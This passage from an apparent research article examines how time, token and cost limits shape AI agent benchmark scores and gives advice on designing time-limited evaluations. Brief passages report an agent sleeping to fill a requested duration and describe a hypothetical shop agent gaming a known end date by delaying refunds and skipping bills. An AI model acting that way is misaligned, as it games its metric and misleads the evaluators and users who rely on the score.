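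The other ten eight-hour runs took more than four hours, so some of the better designs would not have fitted into the shorter limit. But the shorter limit clearly lowered scores even though it didn't interrupt any runs. On a storm-surge forecasting task, doubling the limit from four hours to eight raised Opus's score by 7.1 points, and again no run reached the limit. Doubling it from eight hours to sixteen on the aircraft task added another 10.8 points. This figure is less certain because its interval runs from 2.1 to 19.3 and the eight-hour runs took place three days earlier.

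GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked on the aircraft task for about 1.6 hours whether it had eight hours or sixteen, and its score was the same. It also used all its flights and stopped about 16 minutes after the last one, but it didn't slow down when it had more time. Across all 26 tasks, though, doubling the limit made GLM work about 1.85 times as long. It used 80% of the available time under half the limit and 74% under the full limit. Its average reward on the aircraft task was below that of the unchanged starting design, so it may have lacked the skill to improve the aircraft with more time.

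The number of runs that time out is a poor guide to how much a time limit affects scores, because an agent that stops early can lose as much from a shorter limit as one that works to the deadline. In an experiment on five tasks, halving the limit lowered Opus's task reward by 10.2 points and Sol's by 7.9. Opus never ran out of time in these runs, while Sol used more than 97% of its limit in most of them. On four of the five tasks, Opus read its deadline in its first or second step and stopped when too little time remained for another change and a full check.

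### Too slow or unable?

Timeouts are much more common on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the command-line benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% with the Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Claude Code, although each harness ran a different set of models. A timed-out run can still pass because the verifier grades whatever the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs it graded did pass.

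These figures don't show how many failures more time would fix, because an agent can reach the limit either while making progress or while hopelessly stuck. To separate the two cases, Buchanan and colleagues gave a subset of agents up to 32 times the normal limit. Few timeouts remained, except among the small Qwen 3.5 models. Some tasks still went unsolved, and the smaller open models leveled off at a lower share of solved tasks than the strongest ones did.

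At the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. Most of that gap closed when both had 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mainly slowed the models down, and with enough time they could do nearly the same work in it.

Some simple algebra shows how speed turns into points. Let S(T) be an agent's score with time limit T, and suppose that a second agent does exactly the same work but takes twice as long over every step. The second agent's score at T is then S(T/2), and the faster agent leads by

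S(T) − S(T/2),

which is what the faster agent gained from its last doubling of the limit. If scores have leveled off by T, the lead is zero. If they are still rising, it can be large. A half-speed copy of Fable would score about 43.5% on OWE-Bench at the full limit and fall just behind Astra's 44.2%, although it could do everything that Fable can.

The time a run takes also depends on how busy the developer's servers are, so a time-limited score measures both the agent and the service. A company that needs an answer within the hour has good reason to count both. A safety team that wants to know whether an agent can do something dangerous at all should care much more about where the score levels off as the time limit increases, because a determined attacker can wait.

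### Can agents keep to a schedule?

If agents plan around their limits, they need some idea of how long their work takes. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. They removed the benchmarks' own time limits and asked each agent to work for a specified time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the longest requested time was usually 16 times the shortest. Agents could stop early or run over, up to a hidden cutoff.

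| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which it missed | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 usually ran over time on the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on some of the tasks, and found that most of the difference between Fable and Astra depended on the model rather than the harness.

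These results are compatible with those from OWE-Bench, where Fable 5.2 used nearly the same share of every limit. Fable 5.2 is a newer model, and a limit is a different instruction from a request to keep working. The kind of task also matters, and OWE-Bench consists entirely of open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. On open-ended tasks, Fable 5.1's runtime grew roughly in proportion to the requested time raised to the power 0.77, so a request for 16 times as long makes it work about 8.5 times as long. On other tasks the power was 0.16, so the same request makes it work only about 1.6 times as long.

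Runtime alone is weak evidence of effort, because an agent can also fill the requested time without doing anything useful. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read 49 transcripts in which Astra had finished on time, excluding simple question-answering tasks. In 11 of them, Astra was still changing its result near the end or waiting for a job it needed. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then slept.

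For all three agents, the score at the longest request was the same as at the shortest on nearly two-thirds of the tasks, higher on about a quarter, and lower on about one in eight. With only one run per task at each request, some of these differences must be luck. Many of the tasks are questions or short jobs that an agent either solves quickly or not at all, so extra time helps much less than on OWE-Bench.

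Agents were also poor at predicting how long they would need. When no duration was requested, Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9 and Sol's by 3.8, and most were too high. Their estimates after finishing a task were much more accurate, but mainly because they could read the timestamps in their own transcripts. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other clues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. An agent that paces itself well is probably relying on a clock, so a harness that hides the time could change its score.

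### One long run or several short ones

The same total time can be used for one long run or for several short ones, from which someone picks the best. In METR's RE-Bench, an early example from 2024, the winner depended on the total time allowed. With two hours in total for an AI research task, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Each total could be split into several attempts, and according to Cole and colleagues, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones. Those agents are long out of date, so the results are little evidence of who would win now.

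Cole and colleagues ran Opus and Sol on five tasks, giving the agent either one run with the full time limit or two independent runs with half the limit each. When it had two runs, the agent submitted whichever result scored better on the provided cases. The 1,440 runs allowed 48 comparisons per model and task. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). A half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full one, and choosing the better of two recovered only 4.0 of those points.

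The results for each task, with the two models averaged and the task rewards multiplied by 100, show where the difference comes from:

| Task | One full run | Better of two half-length runs | Lost by halving the time | Won back by choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model to handle longer texts | 53.3 | 40.6 | 17.8 | 5.1 |
| Concrete buildings | 43.8 | 36.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Aircraft design | 63.0 | 56.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
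| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | 36.0 | 35.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Arranging a program's functions in memory | 64.4 | 64.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

Two short runs are better than one long run when choosing the better result gains more than halving the time loses. Training a model for half as long lowers the score by more than this choice can recover. On the satellite task, halving the time does little harm, but the provided cases are nearly useless for choosing, since they identified the better run only about 50% of the time. If an agent could always identify its better run, two short runs would win on the last two tasks in the table, by 1.9 and 3.4 points, and still lose on the other three. Short runs are therefore most attractive when results vary a lot and the agent can check them reliably, as on RE-Bench, where agents could see the scoring function.

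Whether eight short runs beat one long run also depends on how much the agent gains from time. Fable scores 32.5 points less at an eighth of the limit than at the full limit. At the full limit, the best of its eight runs on each task is only 13.7 points above its average, so even a perfect choice among eight short runs would probably not make up the loss. DeepSeek loses only 5.8 points at an eighth of the limit, and its best of eight is 11.0 points above its average. On OWE-Bench, using the provided cases to choose a run captures about half of the gap between the best run and the average, so DeepSeek would score about the same either way. This estimate is crude, because short runs may vary less than long ones.

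Several short runs can also be worthwhile when the user wants many results instead of one. In *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents write new training tasks for another model. The agent sees an existing task and records of the model's attempts at it, then must write a different task that exposes the same habits. The model must solve the new task in one to four of six attempts. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes, which is enough time for four of the shorter runs.

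The likely reason is that an agent has to let the model try its new task, adjust the task and test again to find out how hard it is. If one attempt by the model takes up much of the limit, the agent has to guess the difficulty and submit the task. But the longer runs also used a higher reasoning effort, so Luo and colleagues claim only that the score went up, and don't attribute the size of the increase to time alone.

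Although the score nearly tripled, the cost and working time per usable task hardly changed. They were $11.88 and 244 minutes with the short limit, and $12.62 and 230 minutes with the long one. These figures imply that about 19% of the short runs and 60% of the long ones produced a usable task. A long run took about as much working time as three short ones, which would produce 0.56 usable tasks on average, compared with 0.60 for the long run. A company that wants a large collection of tasks would therefore get about the same number either way. But if it needs a new version of one particular task, a long run is the better choice, because it would succeed about 60% of the time, while three short runs would succeed at least once no more than 46% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

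## Designing a time-limited evaluation

A time limit can determine the ranking, so it deserves as much thought as the tasks and weights. The designer has to decide what counts toward the limit, how long it should be, what to tell the agent about it, and which version of the work to grade.

### What the limit counts

| Unit | What it favors | Noise it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Fast models, and harnesses that do several things at once | Busy servers, slow machines |
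| Active time | The same, but it leaves out some delays the agent didn't cause | The designer's choice of which delays to leave out |
| Tokens | Models that reason briefly, and agents that wait for slow tools | Models split text into tokens differently |
| Money | Cheap models | Price changes and discounts |
| Actions | Agents that think for a long time before each move, as in ARC-AGI-3 | What counts as one action |

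Time and tokens diverge when tools are slow. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, split the length of a run into two parts:

total time = Σ generation time + Σ tool time,

where each sum runs over the agent's steps. Suppose one model needs 2 seconds of generation per step, another needs 10, and both have ten minutes. If tools respond instantly, they get 300 steps and 60. If every tool call takes 50 seconds, they get 11 and 10, so the fast model has lost nearly all of its advantage.

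Ma and colleagues observed this shift with six sizes of the Qwen3 model in four text-based games. With no tool delay and a limit of one to two minutes, the model with 8 billion parameters beat those with 14 and 32 billion in one game. With delays of about 50 seconds, the largest model was best in all four. A time limit therefore mainly rewards speed when tools are fast, and the quality of each step when they are slow. A token limit would not account for the delays.

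The choice between a time limit and a token limit also determines which agents run out first. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) tested seven models on eight tasks in improving chip designs. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the most tokens, with a median of about 208,000, but took 112 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 201,000 tokens and took 656 seconds. Haiku would have run out first under a tight token limit, and Gemini under a tight time limit.

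A token limit can especially penalize models that reason at length. In a separate set of 60 tasks, Bhadra first capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, and three models reached the cap without producing readable code on as many as 22 tasks. When Bhadra raised the cap to 16,384, one model rose from fifth place to first. The higher cap may not explain the whole rise, because the developers could have updated their models in the eight days between the tests, and Bhadra had also improved the code that reads the answers.

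Money is often the unit closest to what a buyer cares about, but using it makes the evaluation depend on a price list. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. Each model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each attempt ended after $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other models resolved none.

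Astra's two successes took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247. At about $15 an hour, the $300 budget lasts about 20 hours, so money ran out long before time did. An agent would reach the time limit first only if it spent less than about $4 an hour. Epoch AI (2026) keeps the same two limits for later models. That makes the conditions easy to state, but a later model could do better because it is more capable or because its tokens are cheaper.

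Designers who set a money limit should also specify which costs it includes. The costs per attempt on OWE-Bench include the model but not the hardware. On the seven tasks that provide a graphics processor, Cole and colleagues report that models used between 51 and 714 of the 740 processor-hours available, so including hardware would raise the cost of some agents much more than others.

### How long to allow

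A time limit has to leave enough time for a correct solution to run. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench tasks that had too little time, memory or processing power, they allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier needed. The margin keeps a correct solution from failing because the machine is slightly slow. They decided against tuning the limits for each task because that would have required repeated tests and added another subjective choice.

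This rule sets only a minimum for the time limit. A known solution may run in ten seconds even if finding it takes a skilled person all day. The rule would then require only 15 seconds, plus time for the verifier. Buchanan and colleagues call any fixed budget an arbitrary operating point and recommend testing how sensitive the results are to the budget.

If the evaluation is meant for users, the limit can come from their deadlines. A company that starts jobs in the evening and reads the results in the morning might allow 12 hours. A limit based on how long skilled people take is useful for comparing agents with people, but giving both the same number of hours doesn't give them the same resources. An agent can run many commands at once, and an hour of its work may cost much more or less than an hour of a person's. On RE-Bench, agents scored higher than people with two hours but lower with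 32, so picking a single limit based on human time would have determined which group came out ahead.

If the limit is close to the usual cost of a success, the result depends heavily on luck. Adamczewski and Bloom let Astra make further attempts with various budgets and settings. Including the benchmark run, it resolved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts, for $47 to $271, and the other in all four, for $154 to $249. All ten successes cost less than $300, but only six cost less than $200. A $200 limit could therefore have made Astra look unreliable on problems it solved every time, unless it had spent less when told to.

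Long limits also use resources that could go toward more tasks. One pass through OWE-Bench already allows 257 hours of agent time. Doubling the limits and halving the number of tasks to compensate would raise the standard error of the aggregate score by a factor of about 1.4. Longer limits are worth the larger error if the work people care about takes that long, but not if agents stop improving before the shorter limit.

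### What the agent knows

Agents usually do better when they know the deadline and can plan for it. If users will state deadlines, the evaluation should too. It should also provide a clock, because an agent may have no other way to tell how long its reasoning took.

Models often miss a time limit even when they can check a clock. Ma and colleagues gave models a timer on three sets of reasoning questions and allowed 75% of their usual time. In one set, GPT-5.1 used the timer on only 8% of the questions and finished 34% of the set on time. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 used it on every question but finished only a third on time. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to manage its time finished between 52% and 56% of the questions on time in each set. Late answers counted as wrong, so a score under such a tight limit measures time management as well as reasoning.

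Showing an agent the wrong remaining budget can be worse than showing it none. Astra's prices were unpublished when Adamczewski and Bloom tested it, so their harness used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to reach $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a third resolution, which had cost $405. But Astra had also seen the wrong figures during its attempts, and its budget tool showed about $140 left when it had already spent $300. They couldn't tell from the recalculated costs what Astra would have done with the right figure.

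Hiding the time limit is reasonable when users may interrupt the work without warning. The agent then has to keep a usable version ready at all times. An evaluator can test this by drawing stopping times at random, but should use the same set for every agent so that none gets more time by chance.

### Stopping the agent

A soft stop lets the current step finish. Bhadra's harness checks tokens, time and tool calls only between steps, so a long step can run past the limit. The verifier then grades whatever the agent has at the next check. With a one-hour limit, an agent that starts a 40-minute job after 59 minutes would get 99 minutes, while an agent that divides the same job into short steps would get hardly any extra time.

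A hard stop treats agents equally, but it can interrupt an agent halfway through changing a file. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026), a set of four data-science competitions, stops agents after 4, 10 or 20 minutes. Apart from a small allowance for timing errors, a late run fails even if it produced a valid submission. Grading time doesn't count toward the limit. A more lenient rule would grade the last complete submission before the deadline, which removes the benefit of running over and the penalty for being interrupted.

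The effect of a timeout also depends on how the evaluator combines runs. Pinchuk's main score uses the median of the first five successful runs and reports the success rate separately. An agent that times out in half its runs can therefore get the same main score as one that always finishes. If missed deadlines matter, they should count as failures in the main score.

Designers sometimes estimate the effect of a shorter limit by counting only what past runs had finished by then. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs that detect known types of security flaw, with 50 minutes of active time per task. The average success rate across 21 combinations of model and harness was 32.3%. It falls to 26.1% if only final programs completed within 30 minutes count, and to 7.2% with a ten-minute cutoff. The last ten minutes added 2.3 points, so a 40-minute limit might give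 nearly the same average.

Truncating 50-minute runs at ten minutes doesn't reliably show how agents would score under a ten-minute limit, because the agents had planned for 50 minutes. An agent may have had a working program after eight minutes and spent another five testing it. Truncation would count that run as unfinished, but with a ten-minute limit the agent might have submitted in time, so the estimate would be too low. The estimate can also be too high, because an agent may do less work when told it has less time, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on OWE-Bench's aircraft task. He et al. therefore say that their curves show when agents finished under the 50-minute limit, and that shorter deadlines remain untested.

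### Which result to grade

Grading the last state is simple, but it penalizes an agent that breaks something just before the end. Grading the last submission lets the agent choose which version is graded, which also tests whether it can recognize its best work. On OWE-Bench's aircraft task, some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one. Cole and colleagues found that, across all tasks, the chosen version scored on average less than 2 points below the run's best.

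Grading the best submission removes that penalty, but only the evaluator can tell which submission is best on the hidden cases. This rule also gives an agent that submits more often more chances at a lucky score. Claude models submitted about twice as many versions as GPT models on OWE-Bench, so the rule could favor them even if their typical submissions were no better.

The evaluator can also grade the work at several limits and publish the whole curve. Take two invented agents, P and Q:

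| Time limit | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 42 | 44 | 45 |
| Q | 20 | 34 | 46 | 57 |

Agent P scores higher than agent Q at one and two hours, but lower at four and eight. If the scores change steadily between the measured points, Q catches up after about 3.6 hours. With a single time limit, the choice of limit therefore determines which agent scores higher, and an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the results can make either agent win.

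Averaging doesn't avoid the choice. With equal weight on the four limits, P leads by 42.8 to 39.3. Averaging over clock time instead gives each interval a weight equal to its length:

P: (1 × 41 + 2 × 43 + 4 × 44.5) / 7 = 43.6

Q: (1 × 27 + 2 × 40 + 4 × 51.5) / 7 = 44.7

Here 41 is P's average between one and two hours, and so on. Q now leads because the last four hours make up more than half of the total. The first average gives each doubling of the limit equal weight, and the second gives each hour equal weight. Weights based on real deadlines would be better than either. If some jobs have to finish in one hour and the rest can take eight, Q is the better choice when more than 62.5% of the jobs can take eight.

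Using each agent's score at its best time limit can hide the difference completely. Pinchuk rescales the results at each limit so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then uses each model's highest rescaled score in each competition. By this rule, P gets 1 for its lead at one hour and Q gets 1 for its lead at eight, so they tie. The instructions in *TML-bench* also change with the limit, so differences in its results between limits don't reflect time alone.

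### Rewarding early solutions

Solver competitions have long combined speed and success in one number. The SAT Competition, for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, uses penalized average runtime:

PAR-k = (time spent on solved tasks + k × T × number of unsolved tasks) / number of tasks,

where T is the time limit and a lower result is better. The competition sets k to 2, so an unsolved task counts as twice the limit. Some researchers use 10.

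In its agile track, the International Planning Competition has instead rewarded programs for finding a plan quickly. With a limit of 300 seconds, a plan found within one second earns 1 and a failure earns 0. A plan found after t seconds earns

1 − ln t / ln 300.

Every doubling of the time costs 0.12. A plan found after 10 seconds earns 0.60, and one found after 290 seconds earns almost nothing.

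Suppose two invented agents attempt ten tasks with a limit of 60 minutes each. F solves six in 5 minutes each, and G solves seven in 40 minutes each. The planning score here uses minutes, with 60 in place of 300:

| Measure | F | G | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 6 | 7 | G |
| PAR-2, in minutes | 51 | 64 | F |
| PAR-10, in minutes | 243 | 208 | G |
| Planning score | 0.36 | 0.07 | F |

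A larger k lets an extra solution make up for more slowness on other tasks. Solving one more task right at the deadline reduces the total time by (k − 1)T, which is one hour under PAR-2 and nine hours under PAR-10. The same solution adds nothing to the planning score.

These rules are closely related to the two averages for P and Q. Let A be the share of tasks solved so far, averaged over the clock time from the start to T, and let S be the share solved by T. Then

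PAR-2 = T × (2 − A − S).

For F, A is 0.6 × 55/60 = 0.55 and S is 0.6, so PAR-2 is 60 × 0.85 = 51 minutes. PAR-2 therefore gives equal weight to the average over clock time and the final result. The planning score is the average share solved when every doubling of time counts equally, so it suits users who care as much about the difference between one minute and two as about the difference between half an hour and an hour.

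Both rules need a definite moment of success. For open-ended tasks, the evaluator can apply the same averages to the score over time, but the agent needs to know that early progress counts. Otherwise it may spend the first hours on preparation that improves only the final score.

### When the agent knows the end is coming

Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop, and its score is the cash in the till on the last day. It could spend $2,000 on stock that would sell for $3,000 the next day. It should buy the stock on an ordinary day, but doing so on the last day would lower its score by $2,000. It could also raise its score by delaying refunds, leaving bills unpaid and skipping repairs, since the consequences would come after scoring ends.

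A known end therefore rewards the agent for depleting anything valuable that the score omits. This makes the problem of omitted qualities worse near the end of the run. An agent that neglects its customers earlier may lose later sales and so lower its score, but near the end, the run stops before those losses can affect the score.

Research on reinforcement learning has had to deal with the same question. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of limit. If the deadline is part of the task, the agent should know the time remaining, because the best action can depend on it. If the limit only divides training into manageable pieces, the agent should learn as if the task continued. Many training methods estimate the value of an action as

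reward + γ × estimated value of the next situation,

where γ sets how much future rewards count. At a real end there is no next situation and the second term is zero. Setting it to zero at an artificial cutoff teaches the agent that the future is worthless whenever training happens to stop.

An evaluator can distinguish between a shop that closes for good on a fixed date and one that should continue. Selling off the stock is correct in the first case, but in the second the score needs to include the value of what remains. If the score counts stock at its cost, buying more on the last day no longer lowers it. StoreBench's main measure, growth in net assets, should cover stock and unpaid bills, and its reliability score covers shipping and refunds. The loss of customers who would never return after the last day is harder to value.

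A random end also helps. If each day has a chance h of being the last, buying the stock gains

(1 − h) × 3,000 − 2,000

dollars on average, which is positive whenever h is below one third. With h at 1%, the shop lasts 100 days on average, and the agent has nearly the same reason to buy as in a shop that never closes. An evaluator who needs a fixed end can compare the agent's last days with its earlier ones, to see whether it stopped restocking or paying refunds.

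### Charging for cost

Limits cap what an agent may spend, but they give it no reason to spend less. Some evaluators therefore subtract a price:

net score = score − λ × cost,

where λ is the number of points that a dollar is worth. Applied to four models' average results on OWE-Bench, it gives:

| λ (points per dollar) | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
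| 0 | 54.6 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 12.4 |
| 0.1 | 44.1 | 36.0 | 35.1 | 12.3 |
| 0.3 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 12.0 |
| 1 | −50.5 | −10.9 | 0.4 | 11.0 |

A constant penalty per dollar, λ, can't represent a fixed budget. Fable wins when λ is below about 0.23, Sonnet wins from there to about 0.71, and DeepSeek wins above that, so Sol never wins at any λ. Yet a company that can spend at most $60 per attempt should choose Sol, because Sol has the highest score of any model the company can afford.

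The alternative is to plot score against cost and mark the frontier, which is the set of agents that no other agent beats on both. Six of OWE-Bench's fourteen models are on it, including Sol. Astra is not, because Fable scores higher and costs less. Readers can apply their own budget to the frontier, but there is no single winner, and an agent can be on it merely by being the cheapest.

An hourly penalty has the advantage of giving an agent a reason to stop. If the penalty is 2 points per hour, P does best by stopping after one or two hours, with a net score of 38, and Q by working for eight, with 41. At 4 points per hour, P's best score is 36, after one hour, and Q's is 30, after four. But the penalty also rewards giving up. Llama 4 Maverick spent a median of nine seconds on Bhadra's agent tasks and met none of the eight objectives. With a high enough penalty, it would outrank an agent that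 worked for ten minutes and succeeded. A safety team that wants to know what an agent can do therefore shouldn't deduct points for time.

Rewarding agents for using more time has the opposite problem, because an agent could earn the reward by waiting. In training, Ma and colleagues gave correct, punctual answers a bonus that grew with the share of the time limit used. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Astra to work for a set time, it sometimes slept.

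A price λ makes sense when points have a known dollar value. If a finished job is worth $200 to a company, the expected value of the work minus the agent's cost is meaningful. A normalized score has no known dollar value, so any λ is arbitrary, and the frontier is the better choice for a public leaderboard.

### Checklist

- Limit the resource that users will run short of, and record the others, because agents that use similar numbers of tokens can take very different amounts of time.
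- Choose the limit before seeing any results, since P wins at two hours and Q at four.
- Leave a margin above the usual cost of success, or luck will decide which runs finish.
- Give the agent the correct limit and a working clock if users would, because agents plan around both.
- Save the last complete submission at the deadline, so that long steps earn no extra time and interrupted edits do no harm.
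- Make new runs to test a shorter limit, because agents in old runs planned for the longer one.
- If the work should continue after the deadline, score what the agent leaves behind, or it has a reason to run it down.
- Publish cost beside the score, and subtract it only when a point has a known value in money.
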